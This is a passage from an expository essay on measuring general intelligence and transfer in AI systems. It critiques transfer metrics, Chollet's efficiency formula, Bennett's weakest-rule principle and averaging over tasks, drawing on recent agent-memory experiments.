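Headroom is the distance between the from-scratch score and the maximum, which is 0.90 for A and 0.15 for B. The share of headroom is the proportion of failures that experience has removed. A's failures fall from 90 in 100 to 40, and B's from 15 to 10. This measure adjusts most fairly for a high starting score, and it can reverse the ranking. If B had reached 0.95, it would have removed two-thirds of its failures, a larger share than A. Near the maximum, however, small changes in score have large effects on the share. A system that falls from 0.98 to 0.96 has a share of −1, because its failures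 have doubled.

Someone choosing a system for new tasks needs only the scores with experience, 0.60 and 0.90, not these three figures. Developers can also improve all three by making the from-scratch system worse. Majumdar's breadth axiom partly protects against this because it requires good enough performance as well as transfer. But it doesn't help B, which fails the transfer axiom because it was already good. Defining θ as a share of headroom would be better. Both systems would then pass with θ = 0.3, though the share is undefined when the from-scratch score is perfect.

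The ceiling can also distort comparisons with people. Taylor and Stone consider dividing a machine's transfer by that of human learners, but warn that the result could depend on the choice of task. If people are already good at the task, practicing another one first will hardly help them, so a machine that performs terribly may still appear to transfer far more than they do.

### An average gain can hide harm

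Suppose earlier experience raises a system's score by 0.4 on half of all tasks and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half. The average effect is

½ × 0.4 − ½ × 0.2 = 0.1.

Experience that raises the score by 0.1 on every task gives the same average gain, and Majumdar's axiom treats the two cases alike. But in the first case, anyone whose tasks all came from the second half would be better off with the from-scratch system.

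*SwarmBench* (2026), which tests language models at coordinating teams of AI agents, contains a real example. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 received lessons drawn from another model's work on one type of task. Claude's score rose from 40.50 to 49.39 on open-ended generation tasks but fell from 19.05 to 11.42 on search tasks. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, so the average change of +0.63 makes it look as if the lessons made almost no difference.

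In *Break It Down, Pass It On*, Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) found similar variation between models. Their agents saved a "skill" after each piece of work, as either a written note or a short program, and retrieved the five most relevant skills for later work. The researchers tested 11 models on office work, data science and AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, and compared each agent with the same agent without a memory. When each skill covered a whole task, the average success rate fell by 1.2 percentage points with notes and 4.1 with programs. When the agent divided tasks into steps and saved a skill for each step, the average rose by 1.9 points with notes and 0.5 with programs.

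Results for individual models were much more extreme than these averages. With notes on whole tasks, Qwen3-235B's success rate on AppWorld rose from 7.4% to 18.0%, while GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 27.3% to 17.0%. The average over all 11 models fell by about one percentage point.

This kind of harm seems to be common. In *XferAgent* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered about 48.2% of questions correctly on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, when it had no memory of earlier questions. The paper's method of sharing experience raised this to 52.2%, but every competing memory method scored lower than the model with no memory. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) also reports that experience often made systems worse, because they kept outdated beliefs or generalised wrongly. Its best system had a normalised gain of only 25.4% over the same system without memory.

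Testers have to compare scores task by task to find out where experience lowers performance, and this takes many runs. Suppose a system succeeds about half the time on a task and gets 16 attempts with experience and 16 without. The difference between the two success rates has a standard error of about 0.18, so a drop of 0.2 could easily be due to chance. Pooling the results of similar tasks gives a more reliable answer.

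### No untrained twin for a large model

A tester can train a small network from scratch for comparison, but it's unclear what "from scratch" means for a large language model. Majumdar describes the comparison agent as the same kind of agent without the K earlier tasks, but also allows an agent to start with pretrained weights, the numerical parameters learned from huge amounts of data. The comparison agent could therefore be an untrained network or a fully trained model that has missed only the K earlier tasks.

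An untrained network can't read the instructions, so it would score about zero on nearly every task. Transfer would then equal the trained model's entire score, and a definition based on transfer would become one based on performance. If the baseline is a pretrained twin instead, it already includes nearly everything the model learned from other tasks. System B's 0.85 might come mostly from earlier learning that this comparison leaves out. Chollet's measure tries to address this problem by controlling for prior knowledge.

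Developers could train a second model on the same data with one kind of task, such as chess, removed. The difference between the two models' scores on the other tasks would show what chess contributed to them. But this requires a second full training run, and it's hard to remove every trace of chess from text collected across the internet.

Nobody has a complete list of the tasks in such a collection either, so testers can't say what K was or whether the earlier tasks came from the same distribution as the new ones. They also can't be sure that a test task is new to the model, because the training data may have included the question, the answer or something very similar.

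### An experiment with a language model

Recent experiments mostly ask a narrower question, which is how much a pretrained model gains from experience that it collects during the test. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, gave a 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, a total of 109 tasks in four environments:

- fixing 22 problems in the code of xarray, a software library
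- completing 21 AppWorld tasks that involve the file system
- making 22 measurements in a simulated laboratory
- correcting 44 faulty queries to a financial database.

The model worked through the tasks of one environment in a random order. It made 16 separate attempts at each task, and only these counted towards its score. It could then learn from the attempts and practise the task further before moving on. Because the score came before any learning from the task itself, it measured transfer rather than adaptation. The baseline was the same pretrained model with no memory of earlier tasks. Mirtaheri and colleagues repeated the experiment with five task orders in each environment.

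The simplest way to learn was to keep records of earlier attempts in the context window. The best of four rules for choosing records added one successful attempt per task until the space was full. The table shows the success rates with this rule and the three transfer measures calculated from them.

| | No memory | With memory | Difference | Ratio | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software library | 13.4 | 33.4 | 20.0 | 2.5 | 0.23 |
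| File system | 57.7 | 78.2 | 20.5 | 1.4 | 0.48 |
| Laboratory | 15.6 | 53.2 | 37.6 | 3.4 | 0.45 |
| Database | 28.5 | 32.7 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 0.06 |
| Mean of the four | 28.8 | 49.4 | 20.6 | 1.7 | 0.29 |

The first two environments have almost the same difference, but memory removed about half of the failures in one and less than a quarter in the other. The laboratory has the largest difference and ratio, while the file system has the largest share of headroom. The maximum score is also uncertain. A scoring mistake made one of the laboratory tasks impossible to complete, so the highest achievable score there was about 95%, and the laboratory's true share of headroom is 0.47.

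Mirtaheri and colleagues also let the model update its weights through reinforcement learning. This raised the average to 37.0% without stored records and to 51.6% with them. Updating the weights by having the model learn from a copy of itself that had extra information lowered the average slightly, to 27.1%.

The model's behaviour helps to explain these results. With memory, it spent fewer steps looking up documentation or searching code, presumably because it was already familiar with them. In the database environment, however, it increasingly submitted answers without running any test queries, and it submitted wrong answers more often. Skipping lookups saved time when the material was familiar, but the model also skipped checks that each new task required.

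These are large gains, but the tasks were closely related. The 21 file-system tasks came from seven templates, with three variants of each. In any order, 14 of them come after at least one other variant of the same template, so some of the transfer may just be repeating a known solution with different details.

### Task order and similarity

The order of tasks can affect transfer. The first task in a sequence has no earlier experience to draw on, so the average over the whole sequence probably understates what experience is worth by the end. When memory is limited, the order also determines which experience is still available for a given task.

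One of the rules that Mirtaheri and colleagues tested kept successful attempts and discarded the oldest when space ran out. In the laboratory, this rule improved the success rate by 37.2, 27.0, 9.1, 35.3 and 43.7 percentage points in the five task orders. The model's random choices also differed between runs, so task order may not be the only cause of this variation. An early lucky success could give the model a useful record for the rest of the sequence. Without memory, the success rate varied only between 13.4% and 17.6%, so chance on individual tasks can't explain much of the variation. Twenty-two tasks have more than 10²¹ possible orders, and five runs give only a rough estimate of the average improvement over all of them.

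Backward transfer also depends on task order, and on when the sequence ends. *LifeMem* (2026) tracks an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as it learns nine sets of tasks in turn. The agent scored 48.5 on the first set, simulated household tasks, just after learning it. Its score on that set rose to 50.8 after the second set, fell to 40.3 after the sixth and ended at 44.8. The formula uses only the first and last scores, so it gives a loss of 3.7 points and leaves out the early gain and the partial recovery.

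Transfer usually depends on how similar the tasks are. Researchers can test this by comparing related experience with unrelated experience as well as with none. *EmbodiedEvo* (2026) describes such a test for a coding agent that carries out physical tasks. For each of twelve new tasks, the agent receives lessons from a similar earlier task, lessons from a mismatched one, or no lessons. The mismatched lessons are rearranged from the same pool, so the total amount of material is equal. The agent would be benefiting from general advice if both kinds of lessons helped equally, but its transfer would be narrow if only the related lessons helped.

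For a definition of AGI, a benefit from earlier tasks that don't match the new one would be more impressive. Majumdar's axiom doesn't require this, because the earlier and new tasks come from the same distribution. How broadly a system must transfer therefore depends on how broad that distribution is. If it contained only variants of one card game, a system could satisfy the axiom by transferring between those variants.

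Nobody has found a measure of similarity that always predicts transfer. Taylor and Stone mention a study that proposed three measures and found that none was always best. Feng and colleagues scored each saved skill by multiplying how closely it matched at least one task by how evenly its relevance spread over all tasks. Among agents that saved a skill for each step, the success rate was 22.8% on the tasks with the lowest-scoring skills and 31.0% on those with the highest. When Feng and colleagues split a library of skills in half by score, the higher-scoring half also led to more successes on the same tasks. Similarity to a single task wasn't enough, because very specific skills were rarely useful elsewhere.

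### What practised tasks reveal about fresh ones

A tester may know how well a system does on the tasks it has practised but have no fresh tasks to try. Majumdar uses a result from learning theory to limit how misleading the practised tasks can be. For n practised tasks, drawn independently from the distribution and scored between 0 and 1,

|expected gap| ≤ √(2I/n),

where the gap is the system's expected score on fresh tasks minus its average on the practised ones. I is the mutual information between the practised tasks and the system after practice, or how much an observer could learn about the tasks by examining the system. If the system would turn out the same whichever tasks it practised, I is zero. If it stores a record of every task, I is large. The unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

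With 100 tasks and 0.5 nats, the bound is √(1/100) = 0.1, so a system with an expected score of 0.80 on practised tasks has an expected score of at least 0.70 on fresh ones. With 50 nats, the bound is √(100/100) = 1, which gives no information because two scores between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1.

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved the result that Majumdar cites. The constant in their bound depends on how widely scores can vary. For scores between 0 and 1, the bound is √(I/(2n)), which gives 0.05 and 0.5 in the two examples. Majumdar's bound is correct but twice as large as it needs to be. With 100 tasks, it stops being informative at 50 nats, compared with 200 for Xu and Raginsky's.

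Both limits are low for systems that remember a lot. A learner that only chooses among 1,000 fixed strategies can have at most ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9 nats, which gives a standard bound of 0.19 for 100 tasks. But a system that records exactly which 100 tasks it practised, each drawn from 1,000 equally likely ones, has about 691 nats. For a neural network whose weights vary continuously, the value of I can be infinite if training involves no randomness, as *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) points out. The bound is then uninformative, although the network may still do well on fresh tasks.

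Majumdar calls the theorem a bound on transfer, but it contains no from-scratch baseline. Suppose waiting is a mistake in every game in a distribution. Practising any set of these games would teach a system the same thing, not to wait, so the quantity *I* would be zero. The system's average score might rise from 0.2 to 0.7 on both practised and fresh games. The gap between its practised and fresh scores would be zero, but transfer would be 0.5.

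The theorem implies that scores on practised tasks are more trustworthy when I is small, because a small I guarantees a small expected gap. Majumdar concludes the opposite, that when I is small, observed gains can't reliably establish large gains on fresh tasks.

The guarantee applies to the average gap over many repetitions of the whole process, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. Xu and Raginsky therefore also prove a bound on the average size of the gap, regardless of direction, which is 0.077 for 100 tasks and 0.5 nats. A tester with 100 fresh, independently drawn tasks needs neither bound. The average score on those tasks has a standard error of at most 0.05, however much the system has memorised, and running the from-scratch system on the same tasks gives a direct estimate of transfer.

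## Skill gained per unit of prior knowledge and experience

Transfer scores usually don't adjust for how much earlier experience a system has had. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that a measure of intelligence should give a lower score to a system that needs more experience, or more knowledge built in by its developers, to reach the same level of skill. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that neither it nor its developers prepared for.

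### Two ways to buy skill

Developers can give a program skill at a known task by building in knowledge, as IBM's programmers did with Deep Blue, or by supplying data. For example, a video game program could store millions of situations with the right action for each, and respond to each new situation by copying the action from the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, it could play at any desired level of skill, but it would barely generalise and would be useless at a different game.

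Chollet gives the real example of OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

Like Wang, Chollet considers skill better evidence of learning ability in people than in machines, since nobody is born knowing chess.

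### Learners and skill programs

Chollet's formalism separates the learner, called the intelligent system, from the skill program it produces to do the task. For example, if a training algorithm produces a neural network that plays a game, the algorithm is the intelligent system and the network is the skill program.

A task generates situations, scores responses and may give feedback. In the training phase, the following steps repeat:

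1. The task generates a situation.
2. The system writes a skill program without seeing that situation.
3. The skill program responds.
4. The task scores the response and sends feedback, which may be incomplete or blank.
5. The system updates itself.

In the evaluation phase, the last skill program responds to new situations. It can keep a working memory, but the system can no longer rewrite the program. The program's skill is its expected total score over all the ways the evaluation might go.

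A curriculum is the record of situations, responses and feedback from training. Each task has a skill threshold, above which a program counts as having solved it, and a value, which measures how much solving it matters. A system's scope is the set of tasks with a value above zero that it can learn to solve.

It isn't obvious how to apply this measure to a language model. If the training algorithm is the intelligent system, the trained model is a skill program. If the trained model is the intelligent system because it learns within its context window, everything relevant it learned in training counts as prior knowledge.

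### Priors, experience and difficulty

Chollet measures knowledge with relative Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity H(s) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces s, and the relative complexity H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that produces s given t as input. The second edition of a textbook may have high complexity, but its complexity relative to the first edition is low if only a few pages changed.

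Let S be the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold, and suppose that H(S) is 100 bits.

**Priors** are the share of S that the initial system already explains:

P = (H(S) − H(S | initial system)) / H(S).

If 90 bits are still missing, P is 0.1. Irrelevant knowledge has almost no effect on P, so a chess learner that also stores a thousand recipes has about the same priors for chess as one that doesn't.

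**Experience** is the relevant information that training offers. At each step, it is the amount by which the new data could shorten the missing part of S, given what the system knows at that moment:

E = Σ (H(S | system) − H(S | system, new data)) / H(S),

where the sum runs over all training steps. Suppose the same 20-bit clue appears again and again. A fast learner absorbs it at once, and its experience is 0.2 however often the clue returns. A slow learner that absorbs half of what remains each time is charged for 20 bits, then 10, then 5, and its experience approaches 0.4.

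**Generalisation difficulty** is the share of S that is still missing when the initial system is combined with the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training:

GD = H(S | shortest training solution, initial system) / H(S).

Chollet describes this as the share that is "explained", but the formula gives the unexplained share. The formula must be right, because he says that a task has zero difficulty when the shortest training solution is good enough for the evaluation. He makes the opposite mistake when he describes priors.

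Chollet uses labelled points on a line to illustrate difficulty. In training, −0.75 is labelled false and 0.15 is labelled true. One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if the number is above zero". This rule fails on a later point, −0.1, which is labelled true. A program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearest one would succeed, but it is longer. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future requires keeping information that wasn't needed in the past. AIXI, by contrast, gives the most weight to the shortest explanations of the past.

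### The formula

The intelligence of a system over a scope of tasks is

I = Avg [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)],

where Avg is an average over the tasks in the scope, ω is a task's value and θ is its skill threshold. The sum runs over the curricula C that lead the system to the threshold, each weighted by its probability p(C).

Suppose two systems each reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with difficulty 0.5 and value 1, and each has only one possible curriculum.

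| | Skill | Difficulty | Priors + experience | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| System B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Systems A and B would score equally on a test of skill, but A scores four times as high as B on this measure because it used a quarter as much information.

The formula contains three averages. The least visible is in skill itself, which is an expected score over possible evaluations.

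Averaging over curricula penalises unreliable learners. If A had only a 50% chance of getting a curriculum that led to the threshold, its contribution would fall to 1.0. But, like averaging learning speeds, it also favours uneven learners. A system whose priors and experience total 0.2 half the time and 0.8 the other half contributes 1.25 on average, while one that always needs 0.5, the same average total, contributes 0.8.

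The average over tasks is the least well defined. A system's scope may contain infinitely many tasks, and Chollet doesn't say how to average over them. The scope also leaves out every task the system can't learn, so failures don't lower the average. Suppose one system can learn a single task, with a contribution of 2.0, and another can learn that task and nine others, with a contribution of 1.0 each. If each system is averaged over its own scope, the narrow one scores 2.0 and the broad one scores 1.0. If all ten tasks counted and failures scored zero, the narrow system's average would fall to 0.2, below the broad system's 1.0.

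Chollet requires a fair comparison to use a shared scope of tasks, the same skill threshold and similar priors for both systems. These conditions don't help the broader system, because the narrow system is better at the only task they share. The formula therefore measures how efficiently a system learns, but not how much it can learn. Chollet treats scope as a separate question, and a definition of AGI would need to address both efficiency and scope.

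A system also gets no extra credit for exceeding the threshold, since θ is the same for every system. A second version of the formula replaces θ with the highest skill each system can reach.

### When the denominator approaches zero

The formula allows P + E to be very small. With the same skill and difficulty as before, a total of 0.01 gives a contribution of 40, and 0.001 gives 400. In an average over 100 tasks, one contribution of 400 outweighs 99 contributions of 2. If P + E is zero, the contribution is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

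If a system makes no random choices and ends up with S itself, the 100 bits of S must have been in the system from the start or have come from the training data. P + E is then at least 1, apart from small constants. A smaller total, such as either one in the table, is possible only if the system made random choices or found a different solution.

The second possibility creates a loophole. Suppose a safe opens with any code during training, but during evaluation only with either of two random codes, 100 and 110 bits long. A developer who knows the longer code writes it into the system. The shortest solution uses the shorter code, and the longer code contains no information about the shorter one, so the system's priors are about zero. Training provides no information either, so experience is also about zero and difficulty is about 1. The formula gives an enormous or undefined score to a system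 that has learned nothing.

If the developer had built in the shorter code instead, priors would be about 1, and difficulty and the score would both be about zero. Chollet wants this result, because he says a system able to do a task from the outset should score poorly. For the formula to give it in both cases, it would have to measure priors against whichever adequate solution is closest to what the system already contains, not only against the shortest one.

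Adding a constant to the denominator would prevent division by zero, but its size would affect how much efficiency matters. With a constant of 1, A's contribution is 0.33 and B's is 0.22, so A's is one and a half times B's instead of four times.

### What lifelong learning would require

The basic formalism resets the system before each task, leaving only its built-in priors. It therefore measures adaptation from a fixed starting point and does not count transfer between tasks. Chollet introduces the reset as a simplification and says the definitions can easily be extended to lifelong learning.

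The extension needs a rule for counting what the system learned on earlier tasks. Suppose a system reaches a skill of 0.8 on a new task, either from scratch or after learning 40% of the solution from a related task.

| | Priors | Experience | Difficulty | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Earlier learning counts as priors | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Earlier learning is free | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

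If we apply the formula to the system at the start of the new task, its earlier learning counts as priors. The system needs less new experience, but its priors rise by the same amount, and the task becomes less difficult for it. Transfer then lowers its score. If earlier learning isn't counted, transfer raises the score, but developers can again produce skill by training the system on many related tasks beforehand.

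A better rule would count each piece of information once over the system's whole life. Suppose two tasks have solutions of 100 bits each, 60 of which they share. A system that resets between tasks must acquire 200 bits to learn both, while one that retains what it learned needs only 140. Chollet already defines the difficulty of going from one task to another as H(S₂ | S₁) / H(S₂), which is 0.4 here. The rule would also need probabilities for different sequences of tasks, because order affects transfer, and a from-scratch baseline to measure how much of the efficiency is due to transfer.

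Chollet also sketches a test that comes closer to measuring transfer. Developers train a system on one game, and an independent tester gives it secret variants with new rules. For example, a system trained on Dota 2 might have to learn League of Legends, a similar game. The score depends on how much experience the system needs to reach a set skill level on each variant, adjusted for difficulty and averaged over many starting games. But without an untrained system for comparison, the test couldn't distinguish a good learner from one that had benefited from the first game.

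### Can anyone compute it?

All three quantities depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate in general. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that no program can even estimate it to within a fixed error. The length of any program that produces a string is an upper limit on that string's complexity. But priors and experience are differences between complexities, and upper limits on two numbers don't limit the difference between them.

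The choice of reference machine is also a problem. Chollet notes that changing machines alters a complexity by at most a constant, but Gurevich points out that the constant can be huge and that adding it to both complexities in a ratio changes the ratio. If 1 bit out of 100 is unexplained, difficulty is 0.01. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, the figures become 1,000,001 and 1,000,100, and difficulty is almost 1.

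The effect on the whole formula is even larger. The length of S cancels out of GD / (P + E), leaving the number of unexplained bits divided by the number of bits the system received, which is 50 / 20 for A and 50 / 80 for B. The extra million bits add to the unexplained part but cancel out of priors and experience, because each is a difference. A's contribution rises from 2 to about 40,000 and B's from 0.5 to about 10,000. A is still four times as good, but easy and hard tasks now get almost the same difficulty score, so the formula no longer adjusts for difficulty.

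This language is deliberately absurd, and Gurevich accepts that researchers could in principle agree on a sensible one. He considers the formalism unconvincing as mathematics but useful as inspiration. Chollet presents the definition as one of many valid ones and suggests that developers optimise a computable approximation.

*Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) builds such an approximation, the g-index. A system reads an instruction in English, such as one to search the web and save the results, and writes a program made of connected blocks. The index scores the program by how closely it matches a reference program, so no one has to run it. A task's difficulty depends on how much, on a scale from 0 to 1, its reference program differs from the nearest program in the training data.

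Performance and difficulty raise the score, while training examples and computing lower it. With one type of training task, the contribution of a test task is

√(e^(12θ) × W × e^(10Ω) / (ρ + E)),

where θ is performance and Ω is the difference from the nearest training program. W falls as the number of training examples grows, ρ is a constant that stands for priors, and E is the logarithm, in base 2, of the computing used in training. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues chose the constants and component functions from trends in their experiments.

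The index is computable, but the arithmetic suggests that developers can still raise a system's score by brute force, which the formula is said to make hard. An increase in performance from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies the contribution by about 1.8. If ρ + E is 30, a system could use about 10²¹ times as much computing before the penalty cancelled that gain.

### Values, computing and the human scope

Task values are subjective, as Chollet agrees, and he says that they define the measure's frame of reference. A tester interested in human-like intelligence would give high values to tasks that matter to people and zero to the rest. Legg and Hutter's weights also depend on a choice, but it is hidden in a reference machine, while a list of task values is open to inspection. The values also have to put different measures of skill, such as a chess rating and the number of parcels a robot delivers, on a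 common scale, and no formula can set that scale for the tester.

Chollet's measure does not count computing. Two systems that learn from the same ten examples can get the same score even if one takes a minute and the other tries out programs for a thousand years. This difference is central to Wang's definition, which requires a system to work with limited resources. Chollet focuses on information because he thinks it is the most useful focus for guiding research. He suggests that other versions could also count computing, time, energy or the risks a system takes while learning. Each addition would need a conversion rate, such as how many bits of experience equal an hour of computing.

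As Chollet acknowledges, the human scope is "general" only in a limited sense. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who are good at running also tend to be good at swimming and throwing, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness. Human bodies can do far more than they evolved for, but they suit only a tiny part of the universe, and even the fittest person couldn't survive on Venus or in the deep ocean.

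He thinks the same is true of the mind. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked to find the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They navigate well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. Intelligence tests don't reveal these limits because their designers include only tasks that people can do.

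Chollet concludes that it makes no sense to aim for general intelligence in an absolute sense, and that AI researchers should measure systems on the tasks people can learn. His ARC tests follow this approach. Under it, a system that quickly learned to navigate in four dimensions would get no credit for doing so. This seems acceptable if the result is labelled as human-like generality, but it doesn't justify using that result to rank all possible minds.

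Gurevich also relays a question from Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, about what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. IQ scores, for example, predict success at school. But nobody can check whether Chollet's formula predicts anything until someone computes it, so for now researchers can only check the predictions of tests based on it.

### Bennett's alternative

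Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, accepts Chollet's idea of intelligence but rejects his formula. He thinks the formula is impossible to compute, and probably as subjective as AIXI's performance, because it uses Kolmogorov complexity. *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (Bennett, 2022) instead defines an AGI as an agent that always chooses the rules most likely to generalise.

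His method chooses the weakest rule that fits the examples, meaning the one that rules out the least. This differs from choosing the shortest rule, because a short statement such as "All things are blue crabs" can rule out nearly everything. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) contrasts this principle with two others that guide AI research: preferring simple models and adding more resources.

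Formally, a finite vocabulary of basic facts determines every statement that the agent can express. A rule is a statement, and its weakness is the number of statements that contain it. Because the vocabulary is finite, a program can compute a rule's weakness, unlike its Kolmogorov complexity.

Suppose a learner has found that the left button is correct for a red card and the right button for a blue one. Two rules fit:

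- Press left on red and right on blue.
- Press left on red and right on every other colour.

The first rule is weaker because it permits either button on a green card, while the second permits only the right one.

Bennett's main theorem is that if all tasks are equally likely, the weakest rule has the highest probability of generalising. The card example shows a problem with the proof. There are four possibilities for the green card: only the left button is correct, only the right, both, or neither. Under Bennett's definition, a rule generalises only if it permits exactly the correct decisions. The weaker rule does so when both buttons are correct, and the stronger rule when only the right one is, so each generalises in one case out of four.

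The proof instead counts every case in which the rule permits all the correct buttons. This gives four cases for the weaker rule and two for the stronger one, but it includes cases where the rule also permits a wrong button. The tie doesn't depend on the example, because in any set of new situations a rule permits exactly one set of decisions, so it matches exactly one of the possible sets of correct decisions. If all of these possible sets are equally likely, every rule that fits the examples has the same chance of matching the correct one, as we would expect from the No Free Lunch theorems.

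*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) defends the assumption that all tasks are equally likely by arguing that any other distribution would mean the environment prefers some goals to others. But some tasks may be more common than others without any such preference.

Bennett's experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023) reports tests on binary addition and multiplication, each with 16 possible inputs. A program saw some of the 16 completed calculations, chose a rule, and then had to fill in a missing bit in each of the 16. The table shows the percentage of trials in which it got all 16 right.

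| Examples seen | Addition, weakest rule | Addition, shortest rule | Multiplication, weakest rule | Multiplication, shortest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 27 | 13 | 16 | 8 |
| 14 | 68 | 24 | 46 | 21 |

The weakest rule did better than the shortest in every condition, though with six examples of addition the difference was well within the margin of error. In the 2022 paper, Bennett reports that the shortest rule never succeeded in a trial where the weakest one failed. This is good evidence that weakness can be a better guide than length, but it covers only two very regular tasks and one vocabulary.

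The vocabulary matters because it determines which rules an agent can express and how weak they can be. Bennett (2022) acknowledges this, and in *Computational Dualism* he limits his claim about the best possible agent to a fixed vocabulary. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) shows that if the vocabulary contained every possible fact, every rule could be written as a single fact, so a rule's length would not indicate whether it generalises. This is a strong argument against treating simplicity as objective. But weakness is also relative to the vocabulary, which takes the place of the reference machine.

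Bennett's method is therefore computable but still depends on an arbitrary choice. It chooses rules rather than scoring existing systems, and it has no term for built-in knowledge. He gives the example of DeepMind's Apperception Engine, a program that finds rules in sequences and generalises well partly because its designers tailored its language to the sequences it would be given. Chollet's formula would count that language as priors, but Bennett's measure, weakness, is calculated with the language already fixed.

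## What an average over tasks hides

Universal intelligence, Majumdar's transfer axiom and Chollet's formula score very different things, but each averages its scores over tasks. In an arithmetic mean, a high score on one task makes up for a low score on another. A system that scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 on four equally weighted tasks has the same average as one that scores 0.5 on all four.

| | Uneven system | Even system |
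|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Score reached on at least half of the tasks | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Score reached on at least three quarters of the tasks | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The geometric mean of four scores is the fourth root of their product. The second and third rows are quantiles, like the stricter figure Majumdar defines.

These measures differ in how far a high score on one task can make up for a low score on another. Suppose a system scores 0.5 on two tasks, and one score drops to 0.25. The other has to rise to 0.75 to restore the arithmetic mean, and to 1 to restore the geometric mean. Raising the other score can't restore the minimum. A quantile doesn't depend on how low the worst scores are, if there are few enough of them. The uneven system would still reach 0.9 on half of the tasks if its two weak scores fell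 to zero.

The best choice depends on how real jobs combine the tasks. If each job involves one of the four, picked at random, the arithmetic mean is the expected rate of success, and the two systems are equally useful. If a job involves all four in turn, and each score is the probability of getting through that step, the chance of success is the product of the scores, which is 6.25% for the even system and 0.81% for the uneven one. The geometric mean ranks systems in the same order as these products. The minimum suits cases where an opponent can pick the task, such as an attacker looking for a weak point.

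The geometric mean is still closely related to an expected value, because it comes from averaging the logarithms of the scores. A designer can therefore penalise unevenness by transforming the scores before averaging them. But the result depends on which level of performance is scored as zero. On a test with four options per question, random guessing scores 0.25. A system with 0.25 on one such test and 0.9 on another has a geometric mean of 0.47. If the designer rescales the scores so that guessing scores zero, the geometric mean drops to zero.

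### A lottery between specialists

An expected value can also hide differences between one run of a system and the next. Suppose a chess specialist wins every game but can't translate, and a translation specialist can't play chess. A third system tosses a coin at the start of each task to decide which specialist to act like until the task ends. Its expected score is 0.5 at both chess and translation.

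In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) prove that agents can be combined into a weighted mixture whose expected reward in any environment is the weighted average of its members' expected rewards. The mixture's universal intelligence is therefore the same weighted average of its members' universal intelligence, as is its score on any other measure that adds up weighted expected rewards.

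Such an agent was hard to define mathematically because an agent in Legg and Hutter's framework responds only to its history and has nowhere to store the result of a coin toss. The solution uses the agent's past actions as its memory. Suppose a mixture has two equally weighted members, one that always presses left and one that always presses right. The mixture presses left in the first round with probability ½. If it does, only the first member could have produced that history, so the mixture keeps pressing left. In a game won only by making three identical presses in a row, the mixture always wins, as both of its members do, but an agent that tosses a new coin every round wins a quarter of the time.

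Alexander and colleagues present this mixture as a safe way to combine agents, because the agents' weaknesses can't compound each other, but it is a problem for a measure of generality. A steady generalist that wins half its chess games and gets half its translations right has the same expected score as the mixture on each task, so no choice of weights can separate them, and neither can a geometric mean of the expected scores.

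Suppose one chess player has an even chance of winning all ten games in a match or none, while another has an independent, even chance of winning each game. Both average five wins per match, so only the results of individual matches can distinguish them. The first player always wins ten or none, while the second usually wins between three and seven.

The order in which the tester combines scores also matters. Suppose each copy of the system tossed its coin only once, at installation, and acted like the same specialist from then on. Every copy would score 1 on one task and 0 on the other, so the geometric mean of its scores would be 0. But if the tester first averaged each task's score over many copies, both averages would be 0.5, and so would their geometric mean. To penalise narrow copies, the tester has to combine each copy's scores across tasks before averaging over copies.

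Environments can be mixed in a similar way. Alexander and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, any measure based on average performance across environments equals a constant times performance in one particular environment. A high average over many tasks is then equivalent to a high score on one suitably varied task.

### Ten abilities and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a well-known performance definition that relies on an arithmetic mean. It defines AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from statistical analysis of more than a century of tests on people. The list has ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100.

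| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Recognising letters, understanding documents, writing clearly | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
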